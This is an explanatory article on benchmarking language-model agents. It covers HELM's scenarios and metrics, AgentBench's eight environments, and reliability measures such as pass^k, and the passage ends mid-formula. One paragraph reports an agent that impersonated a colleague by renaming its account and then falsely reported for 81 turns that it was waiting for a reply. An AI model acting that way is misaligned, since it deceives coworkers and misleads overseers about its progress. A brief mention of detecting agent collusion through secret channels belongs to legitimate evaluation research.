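# Evaluating language-model agents and multi-agent systems: HELM, AgentBench and the limits of agent benchmarks

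## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the early benchmarks were mostly collections of questions and short texts. HELM, which a group at Stanford University released in 2022, tests many models on many such collections under the same conditions and reports several measures for each. Meanwhile, developers were connecting models to command lines, databases and websites and letting them act there, and tests of that kind of work soon followed. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) scored 27 language models acting in eight interactive environments.

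An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and acting again until the task ends. Its benchmark score can be a percentage, like a quiz score, but it depends on many more components.

### A quiz question and a task

In MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, the model receives each multiple-choice question once and returns a letter, which a program compares with an answer key. The answer changes nothing outside the test, and no later question depends on it.

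*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a task agentic when it requires the agent to keep interacting with an outside environment, gather information it cannot see at the start, and adjust its approach to what it learns. An early mistake can therefore spoil everything after it. The agent's closing message is also weak evidence of success. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a booking agent that ends by announcing that it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

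### Counting hidden files

One of AgentBench's environments is a Linux command line, and one of the tasks there is very simple: "How many hidden files are in /home? (not including subdirectories)". The wording comes from Inspect Evals' *AgentBench*, a re-implementation of these tasks in an open-source collection that the UK's AI Security Institute hosts. On Linux, hidden files are those whose names begin with a dot, and an ordinary directory listing omits them.

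Before the model receives anything, a program called the evaluation harness starts a fresh container, a small Linux system sealed off from the rest of the machine, and runs a script that puts the necessary files in place. The container is the environment, the software on which the agent acts. The harness then sends the instruction. In AgentBench's original format, the instruction tells the model to think first and then take exactly one of three actions: run a command, submit an answer, or declare the task finished (for tasks that change the system and need no answer). It includes a worked example of counting the files in another directory. In the example, the first command lists the files, but the list is so long that it is cut off, so the next command counts them and returns 220.

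Suppose /home holds three hidden files and one hidden folder. The model might first run `ls /home`, which returns a listing without the hidden names. The surrounding code adds this output, called an observation, to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then runs `ls -a /home`, which also lists names that begin with a dot, including the hidden folder and two standard entries, `.` and `..`, for the directory itself and its parent. This listing doesn't distinguish files from folders, so the model runs `ls -Ap /home`, which omits the two standard entries and puts a slash after each folder's name. Three hidden names have no slash, so the model submits the answer 3, and the loop ends after four turns. AgentBench allows eight turns by default, and an agent that exceeds the limit fails the task.

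Kim and colleagues describe this loop using the history hₜ at turn t, the rule π by which the agent chooses an action, and the environment E. The agent takes the action aₜ = π(hₜ), the environment returns the observation oₜ = E(aₜ), and adding this pair to hₜ gives the next history, hₜ₊₁. The full record of an attempt is its trajectory, which engineers also call a transcript or trace.

Researchers keep trajectories because a result of "failed" doesn't show what went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A pass/fail score would not distinguish this run from one in which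 the agent got the code and then mistyped the last command.

The grader then checks the answer 3. A grader can be a test, a text comparison, a check of the environment's final state or another language model acting as judge. AgentBench's command-line tasks use short scripts. Each script receives the agent's answer and the output of any earlier script, and the attempt succeeds only if every script ends without an error. Most of the original scripts ran a reference command in the container and compared its result with the agent's answer. For this task the reference command was `ls -a /home | grep "^\." | wc -l`, which gives 6 because it counts the folder and the two standard entries as well as the three files. A grader that relied on it would mark the correct answer wrong. Inspect Evals corrected the command and now compares most answers with a stored value, because an agent could alter the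 container and so change a reference command's result.

### What the score belongs to

A language model only turns text into more text. The scaffold is what makes it an agent, and consists of the prompt, the list of permitted actions, the code that extracts a command from the model's reply, the rules for memory and retries, and the condition for stopping. Many engineers call the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness. The scaffold helps the model do the task, whereas the evaluation harness sets up the task, records the attempt and calls the grader. AgentBench supplies both, so all models work under the same scaffold. Commercial agents generally come with their own scaffolds.

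Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The environment and the grader also affect the score. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) succeeded on 42.4% of AgentBench's 144 command-line test tasks, or 61 tasks. AgentBench's scripts judged success, and the model worked with AgentBench's prompt, a limit of eight turns, and a scaffold that removed older messages once the conversation passed about 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A different turn limit or memory rule could have produced a different score for the same model. In October 2025 the research group switched its public code, THUDM's *AgentBench*, to function calling, in which the model returns a structured request instead of free text that a program has to parse. A score from that version describes a different combination of model and scaffold,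 even where the tasks are the same.

Flaws in a benchmark and the choice of scaffold can change an agent's score a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic gives only the combined effect, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the scaffold.

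### Several agents at once

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share an environment, and they may cooperate or compete. Under the definition Kim and colleagues use, an agent system has four parts: a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication pattern that sets who can message whom, and a policy that coordinates the agents' work. The system is multi-agent if the set contains more than one agent. A model that rereads and corrects its own work still counts as one agent because all its decisions come from a single loop.

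One question about a group of agents is whether it does the task better than a single agent would. A fair comparison gives both the same amount of computation, because several agents usually generate far more text than one, and extra computation alone can raise a score. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require chaining several facts when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Kim and colleagues also held computation equal, and found that groups did anywhere from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse than a single agent, depending on the task and how they organised the group. So the question probably has to be answered separately for each task.

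The other question is whether the members share what they know, keep to their roles, or work against the rest of the team. A score for the finished task may not reflect any of this. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, presents a method for detecting collusion in teams that are supposed to cooperate. In its experiments, some of the agents can communicate through a secret channel. A judging model rates the messages there for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and separate measures track what the agents do, because their actions may not match their messages.

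### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The usual headline figure is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. But a model's output normally varies from one attempt to the next, and a user can't tell from a single average what to expect from repeated use. Two other measures account for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and it was already common in tests of code generation by 2024. That year, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. When k is 1, both equal the success rate.

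If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.8, independently of its other attempts, then pass^k is 0.8ᵏ and pass@k is 1 − 0.2ᵏ, where 0.2ᵏ is the probability that all k attempts fail.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.999997 | 0.17 |

After eight attempts, the same agent looks almost perfect by pass@k and rather poor by pass^k. The agent's true probability of success is unknown in practice, so Yao and colleagues estimate both measures from n recorded attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. Pass^k is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@k is the share that contain at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62, and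 pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.98. The benchmark's figure for each measure is the average over its tasks.

The numbers in the table hold for one task, or for a benchmark on which every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two also has a success rate of 0.8, but its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.8, and its user can learn which jobs to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by taking the success rate p for each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results. The predictable agent gets 1, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task gets 0.36.

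Real agents fall in between. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a success rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a fair number of tasks nearly every time. The gap has not closed with newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by success rate and second by pass^20, so even the ranking depends on the measure.

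Pass@k suits tasks where one success is enough and something, such as a set of software tests, can identify the successful attempt. For an agent that handles customers' refunds, pass^k is closer to what the customers care about. The table also relies on attempts being independent, which they may not be. If several attempts run into the same memory shortage, or find files that an earlier attempt left behind, they tend to succeed or fail together.

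### Validity, contamination and reproducibility

NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

Validity means that a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) divide it into task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

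Contamination means the agent had access to the test material or its answers, either through the model's training data or during the test, for instance through a web search.

An evaluation is reproducible if the original evaluators or others can run it again and get the same result within a stated margin of error. Part of that margin comes from the limited number of tasks and attempts.

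## HELM: comparing language models on many tasks and measures, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 a dozen or so organisations had built large language models, and each tested its own on whatever datasets it preferred. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) counted 405 datasets across the published results for more than 40 models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. Even when two models were tested on the same dataset, the conditions often differed. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, some developers had first trained their model further on the task, while others had only put a few examples in the prompt. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier version of the test.

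HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) gives every model the same tests with the same prompts. It has 16 core scenarios, or uses of a language model. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of these scenarios, counting tests run under any conditions. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. Most of the remaining gaps come from models that did not return the probabilities that some tests require.

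### Scenario, adaptation and metric

Each evaluation in HELM combines a scenario, an adaptation procedure and a metric. A scenario consists of a task, a domain and a language. An example is answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. In practice, a scenario is a list of test items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. The adaptation procedure turns a general model into one that does the task, and the metric scores the result.

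For the anatomy questions in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the prompt opens with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about anatomy follow. It then gives five solved questions, the test question with four lettered options, and the word "Answer:". The model may return only one token, and its temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. For a question about the body's ability to maintain its normal state, a program checks whether the token is D, for homeostasis.

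HELM adapts a model to each scenario only by showing it five solved questions, or fewer if five don't fit. It uses the same questions for every test item in the scenario, then repeats the run with two other sets to see how much the choice of questions affects the results. It tests at most 1,000 items per scenario.

| Task | Core scenarios |
|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without the source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU |
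| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (two versions) |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments |
| Other text classification | RAFT |

Liang and colleagues built this list by taking the research areas of a major language-processing conference, identifying the usual tasks in each, and keeping those that ordinary users would meet. An advantage of this method is that it shows what is missing. They point to languages other than English, clinical and financial text, and new commercial uses such as copywriting.

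HELM was meant to measure seven things in each of its 16 core scenarios: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. That makes 112 pairs of scenario and metric, of which HELM covers 98. Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation scenarios, where the researchers doubted, for example, that altering a whole news article would give a valid test of robustness.

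Another 26 targeted scenarios test particular skills and risks, including knowledge, reasoning, reproducing copyrighted text and writing disinformation. The first evaluation covered 30 models from 12 organisations in 4,939 runs, which used 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. The commercial models cost $38,001 to run, and the open ones took about 19,500 GPU hours. The companies supplied credits for their commercial models, and few outside groups could have paid to repeat the evaluation themselves.

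### What the measures compute

HELM uses "accuracy" to mean different measures for different tasks: exact match for classification, word overlap with a reference answer for most free-form questions, and a similar overlap score called ROUGE for summaries. The choice of measure matters a lot, because the ROUGE scores largely failed to reflect differences in summary quality that the researchers could see for themselves.

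Calibration concerns the probability a model assigns to its own answer. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 comments toxic with probability 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM sorts a model's n answers by probability into ten bins of equal size and computes the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is the average probability the model gave them. Suppose there are two bins, each with half the answers. In the first, the model is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time. In the second, it is 60% confident on average and right 50% of the time. The error is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

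A model can have a low calibration error even if its probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to check. For example, a model that gives every yes-or-no answer a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time has an error of zero. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the tenth of the answers in which the model is most confident.

The most accurate models were not always well calibrated. On HellaSwag, the two most accurate models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a model from Cohere, answered about 81% of items correctly but had calibration errors of 0.286 and 0.341. Across all models, higher accuracy was associated with worse calibration on HellaSwag and better calibration on OpenBookQA, although both test common-sense knowledge.

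For robustness, HELM makes small changes to each input that leave its meaning alone, such as misspellings and different capitalisation, and keeps the model's worst result:

Robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₜ s(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

In this formula, t runs over the changes, f(t(xᵢ)) is the model's output for the changed version of input xᵢ, and s scores that output against the reference yᵢ. When answers are either right or wrong, an item counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. The measure resembles pass^k in this respect, but uses altered inputs instead of repeated attempts.

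On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA fell from 72.6%, the third-best score, to 38.9% when misspellings were added. A poor answer to one misspelt version of a question is enough to lower the score for that question, so the model may still have handled most misspelt questions well. But the 72.6% alone would not have shown a user how much the result depended on clean input.

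Changes that should alter the answer are harder to produce automatically. HELM has them for only two core scenarios, BoolQ and IMDB, where other researchers had rewritten the items by hand. GLM, the most accurate model on the IMDB film reviews, lost 1.7 points with the automatic changes and almost nine with the handwritten ones. The automatic method probably makes models look more robust than they are.

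HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case method, changing the dialect of the text or words that indicate race or gender. Where a dataset records who wrote or appears in the text, HELM also compares accuracy between groups. The bias measure covers how unevenly a model mentions different groups and links them to stereotyped words such as occupations. Toxicity is the share of outputs flagged by the Perspective API, an automatic detector. Efficiency covers response time and the energy and carbon emissions of training. Because companies run their models on different hardware, HELM estimates how long a response would take on standard equipment when the model's design is public.

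Models that scored higher on accuracy also tended to score higher on robustness and fairness, which Liang and colleagues attributed partly to how they measured the last two. The other measures gave quite different rankings. T0++, an open model, was the most toxic of the 30 models in head-to-head comparisons and one of the three least biased by gender. Models that did better on fairness also tended to show more gender bias in their writing.

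### How much the prompt matters

HELM tests models under identical conditions to make comparisons fair, but its own experiments show that the choice of conditions can determine which model scores highest. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose among four possible endings to a text, Meta's OPT model with 175 billion parameters scored 79.1% when the program attached each ending to the text separately and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The same model scored 30.2% when the program showed all four endings with letters, as in an exam, and asked for a letter. Random guessing would give 25%.

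All six models in this experiment did worst on HellaSwag with the exam format, so there one could at least choose the method that suits everyone. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, no such method exists:

| How the program presents the options | OPT (175 billion parameters) | Anthropic-LM (52 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| One at a time, adjusted for how probable each option is by itself | 58.6% | 55.8% |
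| All together, with letters | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT leads Anthropic's model by three points in the middle row and trails it by 39 in the last. If each model gets the method that suits it best, Anthropic's leads by 11. The paper says this "raises fundamental questions" about how to compare models fairly, and doesn't claim to have settled them.

Scores also depend on smaller details, such as the prompt's wording and its example questions. On NaturalQuestions with the source passage supplied, one wording gave Anthropic's model 67.3% but lowered the score of BLOOM, a large open model, from around 60% to 8.5%. On the same scenario, OpenAI's davinci model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of example questions. Such large differences between sets were unusual; for 24 of 28 models, the gap between the best and worst set was typically under 0.03.

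HELM acknowledges that some of the differences it reports may not be statistically significant, because it used only three sets of examples and up to 1,000 items per scenario. There was also little information about whether the models had been trained on the test questions.

### Mean win rate

In the 2022 paper, Liang and colleagues gave each model a table of scores and deliberately did not combine them into an overall grade. One model is usually better at some things and another at others, so choosing the better model means deciding which things matter more. They left that to the reader, while conceding that single numbers are useful for making decisions. They did report how often each model beat the others on each metric. On accuracy, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons.

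This way of counting became HELM's headline figure for a time. In December 2023 Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, ranked models by mean win rate. With S scenarios and M models, the mean win rate of model a is

W(a) = (1/S) Σₛ wₛ(a) / (M − 1)

where wₛ(a) is the number of other models that a beats in scenario s. The attraction is that it never adds unlike quantities. An exact-match percentage and a translation score have different scales, and averaging them is hard to justify, but "better than" makes sense for both.

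The drawback of the mean win rate is that it depends on which other models are compared. Suppose A beats B in two of three scenarios. If they are the only models compared, A has a mean win rate of 0.67 and B has 0.33. If C and D are added, and they lose to B everywhere and beat A only in the third scenario, A stays at 0.67 but B rises to 0.78 and ranks first.

| Scenario | Order, best first | A's wins | B's wins |
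|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | B, C, D, A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mean win rate | | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A stays at 0.67 while B rises to 0.78 and takes the lead. Neither model has changed, and A still beats B in two scenarios out of three. Mean win rates from different leaderboards, or from versions of the same leaderboard with different models, are therefore not comparable. Mean win rate also ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 30 points.

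### The later leaderboards

HELM Lite was designed to be lighter than the original benchmark, now known as HELM Classic. It kept accuracy and dropped most of the other measures. Robustness and fairness were dropped because their scores had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because probabilities were no longer available for many newer commercial models. Each scenario ran with one set of examples instead of three. Lite also added medical exam questions, legal reasoning and translation. It was cheaper and easier to read than Classic, but it did not test how well models handled misspellings.

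Chat models created a new problem for HELM, whose prompts give several examples followed by an unfinished one. This format suits models that continue a text, but GPT-4 and Claude tended to reply at length. The team added a general instruction to follow the format of the examples, which helped, but a correct answer in the wrong form could still be marked wrong. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse, which the team attributes to its following instructions less well. Some of Lite's scores were also lower than those published by the models' developers, possibly because the developers had used prompts tailored to their own models.

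After Lite, the project split into more specialised leaderboards. HELM Capabilities measures general ability, HELM Safety covers the risks that Lite left out, and MedHELM tests models on medical tasks. In September 2025, HELM's creator, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, added HELM Long Context (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Its five tasks, such as answering questions about a novel, have inputs of up to about 128,000 words.

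Long Context ranks models by their mean score across the tasks. Adding a model therefore can't change the order of the others, but the ranking again has the problem of combining scores on different scales. Scores for multiple-choice questions about novels range from 0.72 to 0.97, while those for summarising novels range only from 0.110 to 0.176. The gap between the best and worst summarisation scores therefore changes the mean by little more than 0.01. Llama 4 Scout has the best summarisation score but ranks eighth of the eleven models in the results.

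The choice of rule also affects the order near the top. GPT-4.1 is first by either method. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score, with 0.530, and Llama 4 Maverick is fifth, with 0.519. When the same published scores are ranked by mean win rate, with ties counting as wins for neither side, Maverick is second, with 0.70, and GPT-4.1 mini is tied for fourth, with 0.64. Each task has only 100 items, so a score of 0.80 on a right-or-wrong task has a standard error of about 0.04. The models in second to fifth place are probably too close to rank reliably under any rule.

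The centre also worked on the cost of testing. In June 2025 it added a method from educational testing, the Rasch model, which gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. Once the difficulties are known, a program can skip questions that are far too easy or too hard for the model under test and choose those that reveal most about it. Stanford CRFM estimated difficulties for more than 78,000 questions using results from 183 models. In a trial with a model that had played no part in those estimates, choosing questions this way gave more accurate estimates of ability over the first 200 questions than picking them at random did. The trial covered one model on one dataset, so it shows that the method can work without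 showing how much it saves in general.

HELM Arabic followed in December 2025, ranking models by their mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry turned off the "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, wherever they could, and left out models that cannot run without it. This kept conditions equal, but it excluded some models and tested others with a setting that many users would not choose. The top model came from Arabic.AI, which had collaborated on the leaderboard.

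An erratum on 3 June 2026 reported that the first version had left out the context for some questions in two of the seven benchmarks, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. A model that got such a question right had guessed or already knew the answer. Version 2.0.0 corrected the error, and some scores changed slightly. HELM makes all its prompts and responses public, so outsiders could have noticed that the passages were missing, but the erratum came more than five months after the original announcement.

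Active development of HELM ended on 1 June 2026, when it went into maintenance under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The code and existing leaderboards remain available, and volunteers maintain them as time allows. The maintainers still accept important bug fixes and code for notable models and scenarios, but they no longer add features, put new evaluations on the leaderboards or actively support research collaborations. They also warn that parts of HELM may stop working as companies withdraw models or change their APIs. Anyone comparing models released since June 2026 has to run the tests themselves or use another source.

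### Choosing an agent with HELM's results

The 2022 HELM paper states, "Our object of evaluation is the language model, not a scenario-specific system." An agent is much closer to such a system than to a language model. The paper also excludes interactive tasks, including dialogue, and lists planning among the abilities it does not test.

The later leaderboards described above follow the same pattern. Lite has no dialogue, and Long Context has no tool use or realistic conversations with users. One Long Context task contains a long conversation, but it is already written and the model replies only once. HELM Arabic consists of question sets. The project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists ten papers on text, images, audio, tables, business uses, medicine and cheaper testing, and none of their titles mentions agents. HELM also has leaderboards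 for fields such as finance and regulatory compliance, which may include an agent test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a separate project, despite its name.

Some of HELM's results still bear on agents indirectly. Lite is strict about format, and Liang and colleagues defend this scoring on the ground that a scaffold may fail to extract a command from a chatty reply, even if a person wouldn't mind reading one. Long Context is relevant because an agent's history grows with every turn. In the task with the ready-made conversation, the model has to find one item among several similar requests, such as the sixth riddle about cars, and repeat it. The best score was 0.256. A model that loses track of earlier text here may well do the same forty turns into a job, although HELM does not test this.

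How far the overall rankings carry over depends on whether one accepts fixed, simple prompts as a fair test. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" makes a reasonable case for them. If every developer could tune the prompt, the scores would partly measure the tuning. The paper also regards a prompt as something an ordinary user types. It encourages developers to build models that respond well to plain language without "model-specific incantations", on the view that a model needing a special phrase to work properly is worse for most people.

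One objection is that HELM's fixed prompts may understate what a model can do in a good scaffold, and may understate one model more than another. In such a scaffold, developers have adapted the instructions, tools and output format to the model, and often let it reason at length first. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the paper that introduced HELM, accepts much of this. It notes that T0++ was designed to work without examples but was tested with five, and that methods such as step-by-step reasoning might have led to "qualitatively different findings". It suggests that developers should declare how their models ought to be tested.

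The objection seems the stronger argument when choosing an agent. The buyer will use one particular combination of model and scaffold. In the OpenBookQA results, changing only the question format turned a three-point lead into a 39-point deficit, and a scaffold changes far more than the format. HELM's scores can help rule out a model that handles long inputs badly or ignores formatting instructions, if the model is old enough to be included. They give little reason to build an agent on the third-ranked model rather than the sixth, and the only way to find out which works better is to run both on tasks that require them to act.

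## AgentBench: one score from eight interactive environments, 2023

AgentBench tests language models on interactive tasks in eight environments, from a Linux command line to a simulated online shop. A group based at Tsinghua University built the environments, ran every model through them with the same simple scaffold, and combined the eight results into one score.

The first AgentBench preprint, from August 2023, covers 25 models, and an October revision covers 27. Liu and colleagues added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, for a total of 29, in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Scores below are from the ICLR version unless marked with another date.

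### What the agent cannot see

Liu and colleagues treat each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. It has six parts:

(S, A, T, R, U, O)

S is the set of environment states, A is the set of actions, and U is the set of instructions. The transition function T: S × A → S maps the current state and the agent's action to the next state. R assigns a reward, and O is the set of observations the agent can receive.

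For the task of counting hidden files in /home, the state is everything in the container, including every file and running program. The actions are shell commands and answers, and an observation is whatever text a command prints. The reward is 1 if the grading scripts accept the answer and 0 otherwise. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. It is "partially observable" because the agent never receives the full state. For example, `ls /home` doesn't list hidden files, so the agent can't see them in the output even though they are in the container.

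In other environments, the hidden part can be an opponent's cards, the solution to a riddle or the contents of a closed cabinet. The agent knows about the state only through its history, so a scaffold that shortens the history removes some of that knowledge.

### The eight environments

| Environment | Origin | What the agent may do | Grading | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | New | Run shell commands, answer, or declare the task finished | Success rate | 144 |
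| Database | New | Run SQL statements, answer | Success rate | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | New | Call seven query tools, answer | F1 score | 150 |
| Digital card game | New | Make moves against a scripted opponent | 70% win rate, 30% damage | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | New | Ask a host yes-or-no questions | Share of key points found | 50 |
| Household tasks | ALFWorld | Choose from a list of actions | Success rate | 50 |
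| Web shopping | WebShop | Search and click | Match with the request, 0 to 1 | 200 |
| Web browsing | Mind2Web | Click, type or select | Share of correct steps | 100 |

Liu and colleagues call five of the eight environments "freshly created", but that describes the interactive set-up better than the material. The database tables come from five public datasets, the knowledge-graph questions from three more, and the card game from a 2021 student competition at Tsinghua.

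The **operating-system** tasks include questions, such as the one about hidden files, and jobs, such as making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. People wrote or collected about half of the instructions. Eight annotators worked from 6,000 problems on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and spent about two hours on each one they chose. GPT-4 generated most of the other half, and the researchers kept a task only if its reference solution passed its checks.

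In the **database** environment, the agent receives a question or instruction with a table's name and column headings. It sends one SQL statement per turn to a real MySQL database and reads the raw output. For questions, the grader checks whether the answer exactly matches the stored one, ignoring order. For insertions and updates, it compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the table's contents, with the hash that the correct statement would have produced. The overall success rate is the average of the rates for questions, insertions and updates, so each type counts equally.

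GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the insertion and update tasks, although it was also one of the models under test. To check for bias, the researchers had Claude 2 rewrite a small batch. GPT-4 remained better at insertions and GPT-3.5 Turbo at updates, so they concluded that substantial bias was unlikely. But both models scored much higher on the rewritten update tasks, with GPT-4's success rate rising from 32% to 66% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66% to 92%.

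The **knowledge graph** is Freebase, a database of roughly three billion facts about more than 45 million things. It is far too large to describe in a prompt, so the agent explores it with tools that, for example, list an item's relations, follow one of them or intersect two sets of results. The worked example in the prompt asks who designed a rocket engine that burns kerosene and uses a gas-generator cycle. The agent finds the engines with that cycle and those that burn kerosene, intersects the two sets and follows the "designed by" relation. The agent can take at most 15 actions, and every question needs at least five.

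Many answers are sets, so the grader gives partial credit through the F1 score. With precision P, the share of the returned items that are correct, and recall R, the share of the correct items that the agent returned,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that returns two of the four correct items and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

In the **card game**, Aquawar, each side has four fish with different abilities. On each turn the agent picks a fish, a target, and either an ordinary attack or a special ability. In a second version, the players also guess the identities of the opposing fish, and the score averages the two versions. The reward is 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the damage rate (damage inflicted as a share of total health). An agent that loses every game but does half the possible damage gets 0.15.

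A **lateral thinking puzzle** is a short, odd story with a hidden explanation. The agent asks questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, as host, replies "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". In one puzzle, some people go to an abandoned building at night to count the stairs, because they have read online that there will be one fewer in the dark. They return the next day and find no stairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo divided this solution into five key points, so an agent that works out two of them scores 0.4. The scaffold turns the agent's questions and the host's replies into statements, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judges whether these cover a key point. When people checked the system, its measure of progress was about as good as theirs, but it was more lenient on two secondary measures.

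In the **household tasks**, the agent reads a description of a room and a goal, such as putting a clean bar of soap on the countertop. It then chooses actions such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads the result of each. Liu and colleagues estimate that a task takes 35 turns, the most of any environment.

**Web shopping** takes place in a simulated shop with about a million products from Amazon. The agent receives a request, searches, clicks through pages of results and buys something. The reward is

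r × (matching attributes + matching options + price) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

where "price" is 1 if the product is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r is 1 for the right kind of product and falls to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 as the product's title diverges from the target's. Suppose a customer wants a queen-size bedspread in redwood for under $70, and size and colour are the only options that count. A bedspread of the right size and price in the wrong colour earns 2/3. Partial credit of this sort helps explain why shopping scores are much higher than the others.

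**Web browsing** is the least interactive of the eight environments. It uses Mind2Web, a set of recordings of people doing tasks on real websites. At each recorded step, a small language model narrows the page to ten candidate elements, and the agent picks an element from multiple-choice lists and an action to perform on it. A step counts as correct if both choices match the person's. The next page comes from the recording regardless of what the agent chose, so an early mistake doesn't affect later steps as it would on a live site. AgentBench scores individual steps because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

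### The same simple scaffold for every model

In each turn the model writes a thought and then an action, in a format the prompt specifies. Most prompts include one worked example, and the browsing prompt has three. The temperature is zero to make results reproducible. Each model gets one attempt per task and can't draft several answers and vote among them, search through alternative plans, or start again after reflecting on a failure. Other researchers had already published these methods, but Liu and colleagues chose the simplest approach as the "easiest, cheapest, and most common way" to deploy an agent.

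The limit on history works as follows. Let u₀ be the first message, with the instructions, and let the later messages alternate between the agent's replies aᵢ and the environment's responses uᵢ. Before each call, the scaffold finds the smallest r for which

(u₀, aᵣ, uᵣ₊₁, …, uₖ)

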